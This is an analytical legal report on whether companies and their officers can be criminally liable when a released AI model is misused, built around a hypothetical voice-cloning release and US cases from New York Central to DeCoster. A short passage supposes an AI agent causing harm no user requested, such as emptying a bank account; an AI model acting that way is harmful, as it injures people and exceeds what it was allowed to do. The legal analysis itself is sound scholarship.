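# Criminal responsibility for releasing AI models: officer liability and collective corporate knowledge

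## Who decides to release a model, and what criminal law asks of them

When a company releases an AI model and someone outside the company uses it to commit a crime, prosecutors can charge the user. Whether they can also charge the company, or anyone who works there, depends on rules that American courts developed in cases involving railways, hotels, drug makers and banks.

A deployment decision is a company's choice to make a model available, to the public or inside the company, with a given set of safeguards. Foreseeable misuse is harmful use by someone else that the company could reasonably have expected. Connecting the two in a criminal court is hard because one person rarely makes a deployment decision alone. One employee knows what the model can do, another knows how people have been using it, and the person who signs off on the release may know neither.

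Two doctrines might help a prosecutor here. The responsible corporate officer doctrine concerns senior people who could have prevented an offence, and the collective knowledge doctrine concerns what a company knows. Both depart from the ordinary rules of guilt and can be understood only by comparison with them.

### The release example

The following case is hypothetical, and its facts stay the same whenever this report returns to it. A company has built a model that clones voices. A, a tester, finds that it makes convincing extortion calls, in which a familiar voice begs for money. B, who works in customer support, sees complaints from a limited trial of the model. C, a manager, has loosened the filter on suspicious requests because it was refusing too many. D, a vice-president, signs the release based on a summary listing the tests as passed. E, the chief executive, set the release date.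 None of the five knows all of these facts. A user then defrauds hundreds of people with cloned voices.

The user's guilt is easy to determine. Josh Geltzer and Jeff Habenicht, lawyers at the firm WilmerHale, point out in Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* (2026) that a person who commits a crime with the help of AI is as guilty as one who commits it without. It is harder to determine whether the five employees are guilty.

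### An act and a state of mind

A crime normally requires a forbidden act and a guilty mind at the same time. Mens rea is the state of mind that a particular crime requires. According to Foster's *Mens Rea* (2021), a guide for the US Congress, the idea is perhaps a thousand years old, but for most of that time judges described guilty minds in a jumble of overlapping words. The usual modern scale of mental states comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute produced in 1962 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Many states have adopted at least part of it.

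| Level | State of mind about a harmful result | What it would mean for D |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, or intent | The person wants the result | D signs so that criminals can make extortion calls |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | D does not want the calls but is sure they will follow |
| Recklessness | The person sees a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it | D has read A's finding and signs anyway |
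| Negligence | The person fails to see such a risk and should have seen it | D never thinks of extortion, though a reasonable vice-president would |
| Strict liability | None | D's signature is enough |

For a deployment decision, the distinction between recklessness and negligence matters most because it depends on whether somebody actually saw the risk. A person can see the risk without thinking misuse is likely. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021) gives the example of a driver who speeds through a crowded area, which may be reckless even if the chance of hitting anyone is far below one half. Recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustifiable and that disregarding it be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A company could therefore point to the good uses of its model, and a jury would have to weigh them.

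Knowledge in criminal law does not require certainty. A person who deliberately avoids confirming a fact that he believes is probably true is wilfully blind, and the law treats this as knowledge. Under the *Model Penal Code* version of this rule, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not.

Congress never adopted this scale for federal crimes. A commission it set up in 1966 counted 78 terms for states of mind in the main criminal title of the federal code alone. Foster explains that when a statute doesn't specify a state of mind, judges usually presume that Congress meant to require knowledge of the facts that make the conduct wrongful. Few federal crimes require only negligence, though some water pollution offences do. Strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of any culpable state of mind, applies mainly to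 public welfare offences. These are regulatory crimes, usually with light penalties, that protect the public from dangerous goods or activities. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove that sellers of opium and coca derivatives knew the statute covered what they sold. Even for these offences, later judges have wanted proof that defendants at least knew they were dealing with something dangerous.

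On this scale, each of the five looks innocent alone. A knows the most about the danger but decides nothing. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a failure to act is a crime only if the definition of the offence covers it or some law imposes a duty to act, and an ordinary tester has no general legal duty to stop a launch. B is in the same position with weaker evidence, since complaints from a trial do not show what the model did in testing. C raised the risk while trying to cut refusals. Without A's finding or B's complaints, however, C was not aware of any particular danger to disregard, so a prosecutor could readily allege negligence at most.

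D performed the central act but believed that the tests had passed. That honest belief rules out knowledge and, under the *Model Penal Code* formula, wilful blindness. The answer could change if D had suspected what the full test results contained and left them unread for that reason. E picked a date, which is lawful and proves nothing about what E expected the model to do.

### How a company becomes guilty

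A company has no mind of its own, so to convict it, a court must attribute a person's state of mind to it. Under the rule for doing this, respondeat superior, a company is guilty of a crime that its employee commits within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The rule's place in federal criminal law goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909).

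For most of the period at issue in 1904, the published rate for shipping sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per hundred pounds. The railroad's traffic managers agreed by letter that a Detroit dealer would in effect pay 18 cents, to keep him from shipping by water instead. The railroad collected the full rate, and the shippers' agent then claimed the difference back. Such rebates were illegal under the Elkins Act of 1903. A jury convicted both the railroad and its assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy. The court fined Pomeroy $1,000 on each of six counts and the railroad $108,000 in all.

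On appeal the railroad argued that neither its board nor its shareholders had authorised a crime, and that the fine would fall on innocent shareholders. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It attributed the managers' knowledge and purposes to the company because the managers had authority to set rates, the company profited from how they used it, and the government had been unable to enforce the laws against rebates while only individuals faced punishment. The court also dismissed the "old and exploded doctrine" that a corporation cannot commit a crime.

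The Elkins Act contained that rule of attribution. Lower courts soon applied the rule to statutes that did not contain it, as Robert Thomas recounts in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad—Worse, It’s Too Narrow* (2021), and by 1943 the Supreme Court had accepted the practice. Thomas argues that the resulting law is too broad and, more seriously, too narrow.

The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972) shows how broadly a company can be liable for its employees' acts. Hotels in Portland, Oregon, had agreed to favour suppliers who paid into a fund for attracting conventions and to buy less from those who refused, which antitrust law forbids. At one hotel, the manager and his assistant testified that they had twice told the purchasing agent to stay out of the boycott. The agent confirmed this, but admitted that he had threatened a supplier anyway, out of personal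 anger. His employer, Western International Hotels (a co-defendant of Hilton), was still guilty. The judges reasoned that a company cannot escape liability by issuing general instructions unless it also enforces them by means equal to the obvious risks. Proof of good enforcement is of limited help, however. According to Foster, a compliance programme is not in itself a defence, though it may bear on whether the employee was acting within the job.

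The rule's narrowness is less familiar than its breadth and matters more for AI. A company is guilty only if one of its employees is, so when the elements of a crime are divided among several employees and no single employee meets them all, the company is not guilty either. Thomas gives the example of Theranos, the blood-testing company, whose engineers had not made a working product and where only the executives knew that the company was selling one. He adds cases in which a team's work is so mixed that nobody can establish who contributed what. He expects machine learning to make these cases more common, because a company often cannot reconstruct how an algorithm arrived at the output it acted on. He thinks the rule's narrowness is a more serious problem than its breadth. Prosecutors can decline to apply the rule where it reaches too far, and have published guidelines on when to do so since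 the late 1990s, but they cannot supply a missing element of a crime.

The release example falls into this gap because A and B had the warning signs, C weakened the safeguard and D signed. If one person had read the test results, understood the risk and signed, a prosecutor could have attributed both the act and the state of mind to the company, provided there was a suitable crime of recklessness. The rule can also treat a careful company more harshly than a careless one. A company that trains and supervises everybody is guilty if a single employee knowingly breaks the law for its benefit, but a company may escape guilt if its warnings get lost between departments.

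### What the two doctrines would add

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, also called the Park doctrine, a court can convict an officer who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation, even without proof that the officer took part in it or knew of it. In the release example, the case would then depend much more on whether D and E had the power to stop the launch than on what either had read.

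Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court treats a company as knowing the sum of what its employees know, even if no single employee knows all of it. A's finding, B's complaints and C's change to the filter would together count as the company's knowledge when D signed.

Officer liability and collective corporate knowledge assign responsibility for a crime but do not create one, so a prosecutor must start with an offence defined by statute. The obvious candidate here is the fraud, which the user committed. To convict the company or an officer of it through complicity (helping or encouraging another person's crime), a prosecutor would normally have to prove that the defendant intended the fraud to succeed, and adding up what five people knew does not establish that intent.

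The doctrines also lead to different defendants. An officer can go to prison, while a company can only be fined, at its shareholders' expense. The judges in the Portland case still thought the company was the better target in antitrust cases, because it keeps the profit and the people responsible are hard to find in a large decentralised business. They also held that the hotel manager's acquittal did not protect his employer from conviction. Their point about finding the people responsible applies well to an AI company where many people work on a release. But a fine paid out of a large company's revenue may not affect D and E at all.

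A more basic dispute is whether a company can deserve blame at all. Thomas argues that people routinely blame organisations without first identifying a guilty employee, as they did with BP after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers in 2010. Finding a culprit can even weaken the case against the organisation. DocX, a company that processed foreclosures, forged more than a million documents, but it looks less like a wrongdoer in its own right once one learns that its president designed the scheme and taped signatures to employees' desks for them to copy. Sceptics answer that organisations cannot be blameworthy, however natural it feels to blame them. Thomas replies that this would be a reason to abolish corporate criminal law altogether, not to prefer one rule of attribution to another. That is a fair reply to the sceptics, but it does not answer the shareholders' complaint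 of 1909.

### Harm by a user and harm by the model

In the release example, a human commits the fraud. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, might do damage that no user asked for, which would present prosecutors with a different problem.

Geltzer and Habenicht conclude that when a user commits a crime, a company that merely knew about misuse is generally safe, and that prosecutors would look for purposeful help, such as advice to users on getting round safeguards. Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, took a similar view in August 2025, when he said that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse. He was speaking about digital assets, but said the law is neutral between technologies. On November 5, 2026, the department announced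 a Super Intelligence Task Force, using the administration's name for AI. Sidley's *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement* (2026) lists individual or corporate actors engaged in fraud among the task force's subjects. That description plainly covers the user in the release example, but does not obviously cover the company, which supplied the voice model without wanting anyone to be cheated.

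When the model itself does the harm, there may be no human offender for the company to have helped. Prosecutors would have to examine how the company built and ran the model. Geltzer and Habenicht think a charge would probably require repeated, credible warnings of a specific and serious danger, followed by a choice not to adopt feasible safeguards. They rate the present risk to developers as low. They also foresee courts extending *New York Central* to AI agents by asking whether an agent acted within the scope of its "employment" and for the company's benefit. The main objection to that extension, found in Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, is that guilt generally requires both an act and a state of mind, and an AI system has no state of mind. The justices in *New York Central* could attribute the managers' knowledge and purposes to the railroad,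 but on this view an AI agent that empties a bank account has no knowledge or purpose for a court to attribute to the company.

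## Dotterweich and Park: convicting officers who took no part in the offence

The responsible corporate officer doctrine began with a strict liability crime, the shipping of defective medicine.

### The president of a drug wholesaler

Buffalo Pharmacal Company bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them on. Federal prosecutors charged both the company and its president and general manager, Joseph Dotterweich, under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 (FDCA). The act makes it a misdemeanour, a lesser crime, for "any person" to send an adulterated or misbranded drug across state lines. The jury could not agree about the company but found Dotterweich guilty on all three counts. According to the official notice of the case, the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of digitalis tablets, misbranding of cascara compound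 tablets*, the court fined him $500 on each count, suspended two of the fines and put him on probation. (Digitalis is a heart medicine and cascara a laxative.)

An appeal court overturned the conviction because its judges thought "any person" meant only the company, unless the company was merely a front for its president. The U.S. Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943).

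Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the majority that the act was meant to protect people who, in a modern industrial economy, largely cannot protect themselves against bad food and drugs. Congress had therefore allowed convictions without the usual awareness of wrongdoing. He added that a company acts only through individuals, and that by long tradition everyone responsible for a misdemeanour is equally guilty of it. If prosecutors could punish only companies, a fine would be little more than what a congressional committee had called a "license fee" for illegitimate business.

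Frankfurter admitted that this could be hard on an officer who knew nothing. But somebody has to bear the risk of a bad drug, and in his view Congress had placed it on people who could at least inform themselves before sharing in the trade, rather than on a public that was "wholly helpless". His argument depends on who is best placed to find out and act, and hardly at all on blame.

Under the opinion, everyone who has a "responsible share in the furtherance of the transaction" commits the offence. Frankfurter thought it "too treacherous" to define that class of employees further, or even to give examples, and left the matter to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries.

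Justice Frank Murphy's dissent attacked this refusal. Nobody had shown that Dotterweich knew of the shipments, let alone took part in them, and the act did not mention corporate officers. Early drafts had a clause covering officers who "authorized, ordered, or did" the forbidden acts, but Congress deleted it. Murphy quoted a Senate report explaining that the clause would not reach officers who merely assigned lawful work that subordinates then did unlawfully. The majority's rule was wider than the one Congress had considered and dropped, and Frankfurter's opinion does not discuss the deleted clause. Murphy had the better argument about what Congress intended in 1938, but Congress has left the decision standing. In 1948 the Senate voted to limit the FDCA's criminal penalties to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but negotiators for the two houses removed the change.

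### A supermarket chain and its warehouses

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the subject in *United States v. Park* (1975), which involved a much larger company. John Park was president and chief executive of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the FDCA, wrote to him about a warehouse in Philadelphia where rodents had nested among bales of flour. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days at another Acme warehouse, in Baltimore, and found droppings along the walls, gaps under the doors and a hole chewed in a bale of Jello. The FDA wrote to Park about these findings in January 1972. When inspectors returned in March, conditions had improved, but rodents had still contaminated some of the food.

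Acme pleaded guilty, and Park went to trial. He testified that sanitation was one of many matters he assigned to "dependable subordinates". After the 1972 letter he had spoken to the vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was already investigating and would take corrective action. Park did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. Under cross-examination he agreed that mostly the same people had handled sanitation in both cities, that the system "wasn't working perfectly", and that he was responsible for any result in the company.

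The judge told the jurors that they could convict Park even if he had not taken part in the violation or consciously done wrong, but that his title alone did not require a guilty verdict. They had to decide whether his position gave him authority and responsibility in the situation that led to the charges. They convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each. An appeal court ordered a new trial because the jury might have convicted Park without finding any "wrongful action" on his part. The Supreme Court reinstated the conviction by six votes to three.

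Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, agreed that an officer could be guilty without knowing of the violation, but thought that jurors must at least find negligence and that these jurors had received no usable standard. In his reading, the judge had told them to convict Park if they concluded that he was guilty. The judge had declined to define a "responsible relationship" because he believed *Dotterweich* did not allow him to, so the jury was left with the vagueness of Frankfurter's opinion in that case. Park's fine was small, but Stewart was concerned that the same loose instruction could lead to a year in prison for a first offence and up to three years for a second. Officers have since gone to prison under the doctrine and have argued that their sentences denied them due process.

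### The test

Chief Justice Warren Burger's majority opinion in *Park* gave the doctrine the form it still has under the FDCA:

1. There must be an underlying offence, such as holding food in a building where rodents can get at it.
2. The officer's position must have carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or to correct it promptly.
3. The officer must have failed to do so.
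4. An officer may answer that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. He has to produce some evidence of this, but the prosecution must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

Burger wrote that officers must look for violations and remedy them, and above all must set up measures to prevent them. The law requires "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" but not what is "objectively impossible".

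It remains unclear how much the powerlessness defence helps officers. Park's lawyer never asked for a jury instruction on it, and the justices did not decide whether Park's testimony would have entitled him to one. A footnote suggests they would have been hard to persuade. Even if no president can control daily conditions in 874 shops, they wrote, he might still be able to keep 16 warehouses free of elementary sanitary violations.

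Park's real defence was that anyone running a company of that size has to delegate. The majority did not fault delegation, but held that the duty comes with the authority, and that an officer who hands over a job keeps the authority to change how others do it. The prosecutor had argued this to the jury, pointing out that the sanitation system had failed three times and that Park had said changing it was his responsibility. The 1970 letter about Philadelphia mattered because it showed that Park had reason to doubt his system before anyone inspected Baltimore. A president with no such warning would be a more sympathetic defendant, but the test contains no exception for lack of warning.

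### Strict liability or negligence

Burger's opinion is ambiguous about whether officers are guilty because they were careless. He wrote that a responsible relationship "imports some measure of blameworthiness", yet he refused to require proof of wrongful action. Stewart took the majority to be describing negligence and objected only that nobody had told the jury this.

The *Park* test and a negligence standard treat a careful officer differently. Suppose a president orders independent inspections every month and fixes every problem they find, but one night a worker props a door open and rats get into the warehouse. Under a negligence standard, the jury should acquit her because she did what a reasonable president would do. Under *Park*, the prosecutor can point to an offence, her authority over the warehouse and her failure to prevent the offence. She then needs evidence that she was powerless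 to prevent it, which is not quite the same as proof that she was careful. A sympathetic jury might treat the two as equivalent, but the rule as stated is closer to strict liability with a narrow defence than to negligence.

Amy Sepinwall, who teaches legal studies and business ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, reaches a similar reading and defends the result. In *Responsible Shares and Shared Responsibility* (2014), she argues that justifying the doctrine as a kind of negligence gives up the feature that makes it powerful. Companies reward executives when the business does well, even if they contributed little to the improvement. By the same logic, she thinks, an executive can deserve blame for the company's crime because of her position in the company. Sepinwall would confine the doctrine to cases in which the company has committed a crime, the executive is someone people would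 credit for the company's successes, and the punishment is proportionate to the blame.

Most commentators disagree with her. The law professor Albert Alschuler, one of those she answers, compared the doctrine to frankpledge, an old practice under which innocent members of a group could suffer for what one of them had done. Her analogy with pay is ingenious but weak. Shareholders may give a lucky executive a bonus without claiming that she earned it, but a court that convicts an executive declares that she did something wrong. Her argument supports a fine like Park's better than it supports prison.

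### From food to polluted water

The majority in *Park* presented the doctrine as older than the FDCA. Burger cited state cases, including one from Colorado in 1904 and one from Washington in 1912, to support the view that a manager could be guilty because he had the power to prevent an offence. Congress has also written the doctrine into statutes. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon notes that the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act both define "person", for criminal purposes, to include "any responsible corporate officer". That wording largely answers Murphy's complaint about the lack of warning, because officers can see from the statute that it covers them, although the Clean Water Act does not define the term.

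The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Thomas E. Iverson, Sr* (1998) shows how the statutory version works. Iverson founded CH2O, a company that blended chemicals and reused its shipping drums. Washing the drums produced contaminated water, which the local sewer authority refused three times to accept. From about 1985 Iverson poured it away himself or had employees do so, some of it down a drain at his home. In 1992, shortly after announcing his retirement, he bought a warehouse with a sewer connection, and the company washed drums there without a permit until 1995. He still gave orders, and he was sometimes close enough to see and smell the waste. He told some employees that he had a permit, and at other times said that the company would get only a slap on the wrist. He received a year in custody and a $75,000 fine.

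Iverson argued that an officer is "responsible" only if he actually controls the activity or has an express duty to oversee it. The judges rejected this and held that authority to control the activity is enough, even if the officer never uses it.

Yet prosecutors still had to prove that Iverson knew the discharges were pollutants, and the jury instruction also required that he knew employees were putting them into the sewer. His case was very different from that of a president who had heard nothing about the discharges. Under the Clean Water Act, the doctrine meant that the government did not have to prove that the officer personally made or caused the discharge, but it still had to prove the mental state that Congress had attached to the crime. For a knowing violation, which carries up to three years in prison, the government must prove knowledge. The EPA, the federal environmental agency,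 lists a lesser offence of negligent discharge, which carries up to one year in prison for a first conviction.

An officer can therefore be guilty without a culpable state of mind only if the legislature has created an underlying offence that requires none. Richard Singer and Douglas Husak, legal scholars whom Sepinwall cites, doubt that these two cases allow courts to apply strict criminal liability outside food and drugs. Sepinwall agrees that applying the doctrine in another field requires a new justification.

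### Could a prosecutor use it against D and E?

In the release example, authority is easy to prove. D signed the release of the voice model and could have refused to. E chose the date and could have moved it. Leaving testing entirely to other people would not help E under the reasoning in *Iverson*. C might qualify too, since C controlled the filter and the doctrine can apply to more than one officer in a company. A and B had no power over the launch.

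D and E also failed to stop the release. D would answer that the summary listed the tests as passed. Park also argued that he had relied on subordinates, but D's defence is somewhat stronger because nobody had warned D that such summaries were unreliable. It might well persuade a jury, but it does not amount to powerlessness, because D could have asked for the full results.

The doctrine makes officers answer only for violations by their own company, so it does not cover the officer in the release example, where the only crime is the user's fraud. Park answered for an offence by Acme itself, which had kept food where rodents could reach it. If the doctrine also covered crimes by customers, the head of a telephone company would be guilty of every fraud they committed by phone.

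A prosecutor would need a public welfare offence of releasing an unsafe model, and no such federal offence exists. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list that the law firm updated in June, contained one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

Some AI products, however, already fall under the FDCA, which covers medical devices as well as food and drugs. If a company sold diagnostic software that counted as a misbranded device, its officers could face the *Park* test without any new statute. The law firm Hogan Lovells has warned executives in FDCA-regulated industries that prosecutors may combine the doctrine with theories about their use of AI. *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* (2025), a comparative paper on false environmental claims, suggests extending the doctrine to executives who oversee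 automated compliance systems. Even then, the company would have to have committed a regulatory offence. A general-purpose voice model that nobody sells for medical use falls outside the FDCA, and prosecutors would have no other regulatory offence to rely on.

### What a legislature would have to write

A legislature that wanted to reach D and E would first have to define a forbidden act. The FDCA is a useful model because its offence does not require anyone to fall ill. Food is adulterated, and the offence is complete, once a company holds it in insanitary conditions "whereby it may have become contaminated with filth". For AI, the equivalent might be making a model available without carrying out specified tests, or without giving the complete results to the person who approves the release. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, observes that harm from AI can generally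 be traced to corporate failures in areas such as design, testing, warning and supervision. A statute could impose a duty in any of these areas.

An offence defined by its outcome would work badly. If it were a crime to release a model that somebody later used for fraud, releasing almost any capable language model would sooner or later become an offence. The powerlessness defence would also become very hard to apply, because an officer can always prevent misuse by releasing nothing, but cannot guarantee that no user will get round the safeguards.

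Legislators who wanted strict liability or negligence would also need to write it into the statute, because judges might otherwise presume that the offence requires knowledge instead of treating AI models like narcotics or adulterated food. They should name responsible officers expressly, as Congress did for water pollution, and preferably define the term, since Murphy's 1943 objection to letting prosecutors decide who is responsible still holds. They would also need to consider penalties. Under the FDCA, according to Faegre Drinker's *Is This the Death Knell of Strict Liability Crimes?* (2025), a first strict liability offence can bring a year in prison and a $100,000 fine, and prosecutors may charge a second as a felony without proving intent.

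Existing bills offer some wording, but they were written for other purposes. The text released by Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident of certain kinds. A duty based on that definition would not cover the release example, in which one user cheats hundreds of people of ordinary sums. The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposes up to 20 years in prison, but the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026) describes it as targeting superintelligent AI, not the careless release of a voice model.

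Federal policy has been moving away from strict liability. Faegre Drinker reports that a May 2025 executive order declared strict liability offences in federal regulations "disfavored" and told agencies to consider civil enforcement first. The order did not repeal the FDCA's offences and could not prevent Congress from enacting a new strict liability offence, but prosecutors working under the order would have less reason to use such an offence.

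### Whether AI is enough like food and drugs

The case for the comparison rests on Frankfurter's argument that the public is helpless. A parent who hears a child's cloned voice begging for money did not choose the model and cannot inspect it, whereas the company can test it before release. E voluntarily took a well-paid position of authority, and Burger thought the public was entitled to demand vigilance from people who run businesses that affect its health and wellbeing.

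Some advocates would go further and treat the most advanced models as inherently hazardous. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026) would declare their development and release an "abnormally dangerous activity" and make developers liable for catastrophic harm regardless of fault. That liability is civil, however, and liability without fault is easier to justify when a company must pay for damage it caused than when one of its officers is convicted of a crime.

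A bad digitalis tablet harms a patient who uses it as intended, while the voice model causes harm when a criminal chooses to misuse it. That difference is not decisive, since legislatures regulate how companies store explosives partly because thieves might steal them, and they could treat foreseeable misuse of a model the same way.

A more serious difficulty is that an officer may not know what compliance requires. A rat infestation is easy to recognise, benefits nobody, and can be remedied by mending the doors. *Park* relied on an earlier observation that an officer in this position can usually prevent a violation with no more care than society might reasonably expect. It is harder to decide how strict a voice model's filter should be. C loosened the filter because it was blocking legitimate users, and there is no agreed measure of how many refusals are too many. Generative models can also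 show capabilities that surprise the people who built them, as Geltzer and Habenicht note in Just Security. Frankfurter placed the risk on officers because they could inform themselves, but that reason is weaker where the best available tests would not have revealed the danger.

In the release example, A did find the problem in testing, but D never learned of it. Drugs are a better comparison than food, because a valuable drug can also be dangerous, and drug regulation relies heavily on trials, labels and records. The comparison therefore supports an offence of skipping a required procedure much better than an offence of releasing a model that turns out to be unsafe. If the law required whoever approves a release to receive the full test results and all unresolved complaints, the company would have broken it when D signed on the basis of a summary. Prosecutors could then use the *Park* test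 against D, and against E if E had authority over how the company approved releases. They would not have to prove that either foresaw an extortion call. But the conviction would be for a procedural failure, and a penalty proportionate to that failure might look small to the people who lost their money.

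## The DeCoster egg case: prison without proof of knowledge

Dotterweich and Park paid fines. The fullest argument over whether a court may imprison an officer on the same basis came in an Iowa case that followed a 2010 outbreak of food poisoning.

### The outbreak

Austin "Jack" DeCoster owned an egg producer called Quality Egg, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. The company kept about five million laying hens in 73 barns. In August 2010 officials traced a national salmonella outbreak to its eggs. Salmonella is a bacterium that causes fever and diarrhoea and occasionally kills. There were about 1,939 reported cases, according to *United States v. Quality Egg, LLC* (2015), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa. Most cases go unreported, so the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put the likely total above 56,000. One victim, a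 child, spent eight days in intensive care, and the antibiotics that saved him ruined his teeth.

FDA inspectors found live and dead mice, broken traps and a room so full of manure that it had pushed the screen out of the door. They calculated that 1 egg in 516 carried salmonella, compared with an expected national rate of 1 in 20,000.

Tests on the Iowa hens and barns came back positive for salmonella increasingly often from 2006, and the DeCosters, father and son, were generally aware of the results as they arrived. A positive barn test does not prove that any particular egg is infected, and before July 2010 no rule required the company to test eggs after such a result. The company kept selling eggs after positive results and tested them only once, in April 2009, after a restaurant customer in Minnesota had an outbreak. That sample was clean.

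The DeCosters also knew that salmonella could be cleared from a farm, because they had done it in Maine after positive tests there in 2008. They had followed the advice of two consultants, a poultry disease expert and a rodent expert. They hired the same two for Iowa in 2009, but later conceded that they had not carried out the Maine methods effectively there.

Some of their employees behaved much worse. They forged records for auditors, described a flock-testing programme that did not exist, put newer dates on old eggs, and bribed a federal inspector at least twice to release substandard eggs, the first time with $300 from petty cash.

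### The pleas and the sentences

Quality Egg pleaded guilty to two felonies, bribery and selling misbranded eggs with intent to defraud, and to the misdemeanour of selling adulterated food. Jack and Peter DeCoster pleaded guilty only to the misdemeanour, as responsible corporate officers. Prosecutors agreed they had found nobody at the company who knew, in the months covered by the charges, that the eggs were infected. The DeCosters agreed that they had enough authority to detect and stop the sales if they had known. They also agreed to let the judge find any further facts for sentencing on the balance of probabilities.

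In April 2015 Judge Mark Bennett sentenced each of the DeCosters to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. The statutory maximum was a year, and the sentencing guidelines suggested up to six months. Bennett accepted that nothing in the record showed they actually knew the eggs were infected. But he found that they knew or should have known that the filthy barns posed a risk, that the eggs needed testing and that remedies were available. He also inferred that they had created a workplace where employees felt free to ignore regulations and may have felt pressure to do so. Jack had a criminal record, and Bennett had sentenced him in 2003 for employing unauthorised immigrants.

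The bribes are a weaker basis for the sentences than the tests. The appeal court later wrote that Bennett had found the DeCosters knew about the bribes. One witness was ready to testify that Peter learned of the first bribe afterwards and told him never to do it again. Another would have said that Jack praised an employee for getting the eggs "out the door". But the evidence conflicted, and prosecutors told Bennett they would not ask him to find that either man knew of the bribes at any particular time.

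### Three judges and three opinions

The DeCosters appealed, arguing that prison without proof of knowledge denied them due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal treatment, and that three months was disproportionate. In a brief supporting them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, pointed out that the Supreme Court had allowed fines for officers under the doctrine but had never approved imprisonment under strict liability. In July 2016 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Iowa and six other states, upheld the sentences by two votes to one. Each of the three judges wrote an opinion.

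In the lead opinion in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), Judge Diana Murphy (not the Justice Murphy who dissented in *Dotterweich*) gave two separate answers on due process. Several courts had held that a state may not imprison people under vicarious liability, which is guilt for another person's act based on one's relationship to that person. Murphy replied that an officer convicted under *Park* is punished for his own failure to prevent the violation. Jack had decided which barns to test, and Peter had coordinated much of the work against salmonella and rodents. Neither claimed to have been powerless to prevent the violations. She concluded that they had negligently failed to prevent the outbreak.

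Her other answer applied even without negligence. She wrote that due process allows conviction without a guilty mind for a public welfare offence if the penalty is relatively small and the conviction does not gravely damage the defendant's reputation. Three months in prison was short, her court had treated even a one-year maximum as small in 1975, and a misdemeanour conviction would not make the DeCosters felons.

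Judge Raymond Gruender accepted only the first answer. He read *Park* as allowing a court to convict an officer for a subordinate's violation only if the officer was negligent. The *Park* opinion refers to neglect and to the care that society might reasonably expect, and the majority never disputed Justice Stewart's remark that this was a negligence standard. Gruender also thought that without a negligence requirement, any officer who failed to eliminate every possible violation would be a criminal, and that judges should avoid a reading that raises constitutional problems when another is available.

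Judge Arlen Beam dissented. He wrote that nobody at the company had known about the infected eggs, that the company had recalled hundreds of millions of eggs at great expense once the FDA raised the alarm, and that salmonella is an inherent difficulty of egg farming. He relied on *Staples v. United States* (1994), in which the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing an unregistered machine gun because prosecutors had not been required to prove he knew his rifle could fire automatically. Beam doubted that the DeCosters had even been negligent.

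*Staples* supports his argument less than he suggests, because the crime in that case carried up to ten years in prison and the justices treated the severity of the penalty as a reason to require knowledge. His account of the facts is also unpersuasive. An owner who does not test eggs from infected barns will usually not know that they are infected, so carelessness would explain the DeCosters' ignorance. The inherent difficulty of egg farming cannot explain an infection rate 39 times the national one, or the success in Maine.

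Murphy and Gruender upheld the sentences, but they agreed only that officers whom a court has found negligent can be made to serve three months. Murphy alone wrote that the sentences would stand without any culpable state of mind. Beam thought such sentences unconstitutional, and Gruender agreed with him that imprisonment for vicarious liability would raise serious due process concerns.

In September 2016 the full Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the case, though three judges would have granted a rehearing (*United States v. DeCoster*, 2016). The U.S. Supreme Court (2017) declined to hear it on May 22 of the following year, a decision that does not rule on the merits. The law firm Liskow (2017) reported that food and drug companies had hoped the justices would limit the doctrine, and warned that even an officer who had acted to remedy a problem could face prison.

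### Is it fair?

The DeCosters' complaint rests on three premises: prison is justified only for people who deserve blame, people deserve blame only for a culpable state of mind or culpable conduct, and the responsible corporate officer doctrine requires proof of neither. If all three are right, nobody should go to prison under the doctrine.

Gruender read the doctrine as requiring some fault, so an officer who took reasonable care is innocent. This is the best of the replies because it removes the unfairness instead of defending it. But it is one judge's interpretation of *Park*, and the FDA has said in its own guidelines that an officer can be guilty without even being negligent.

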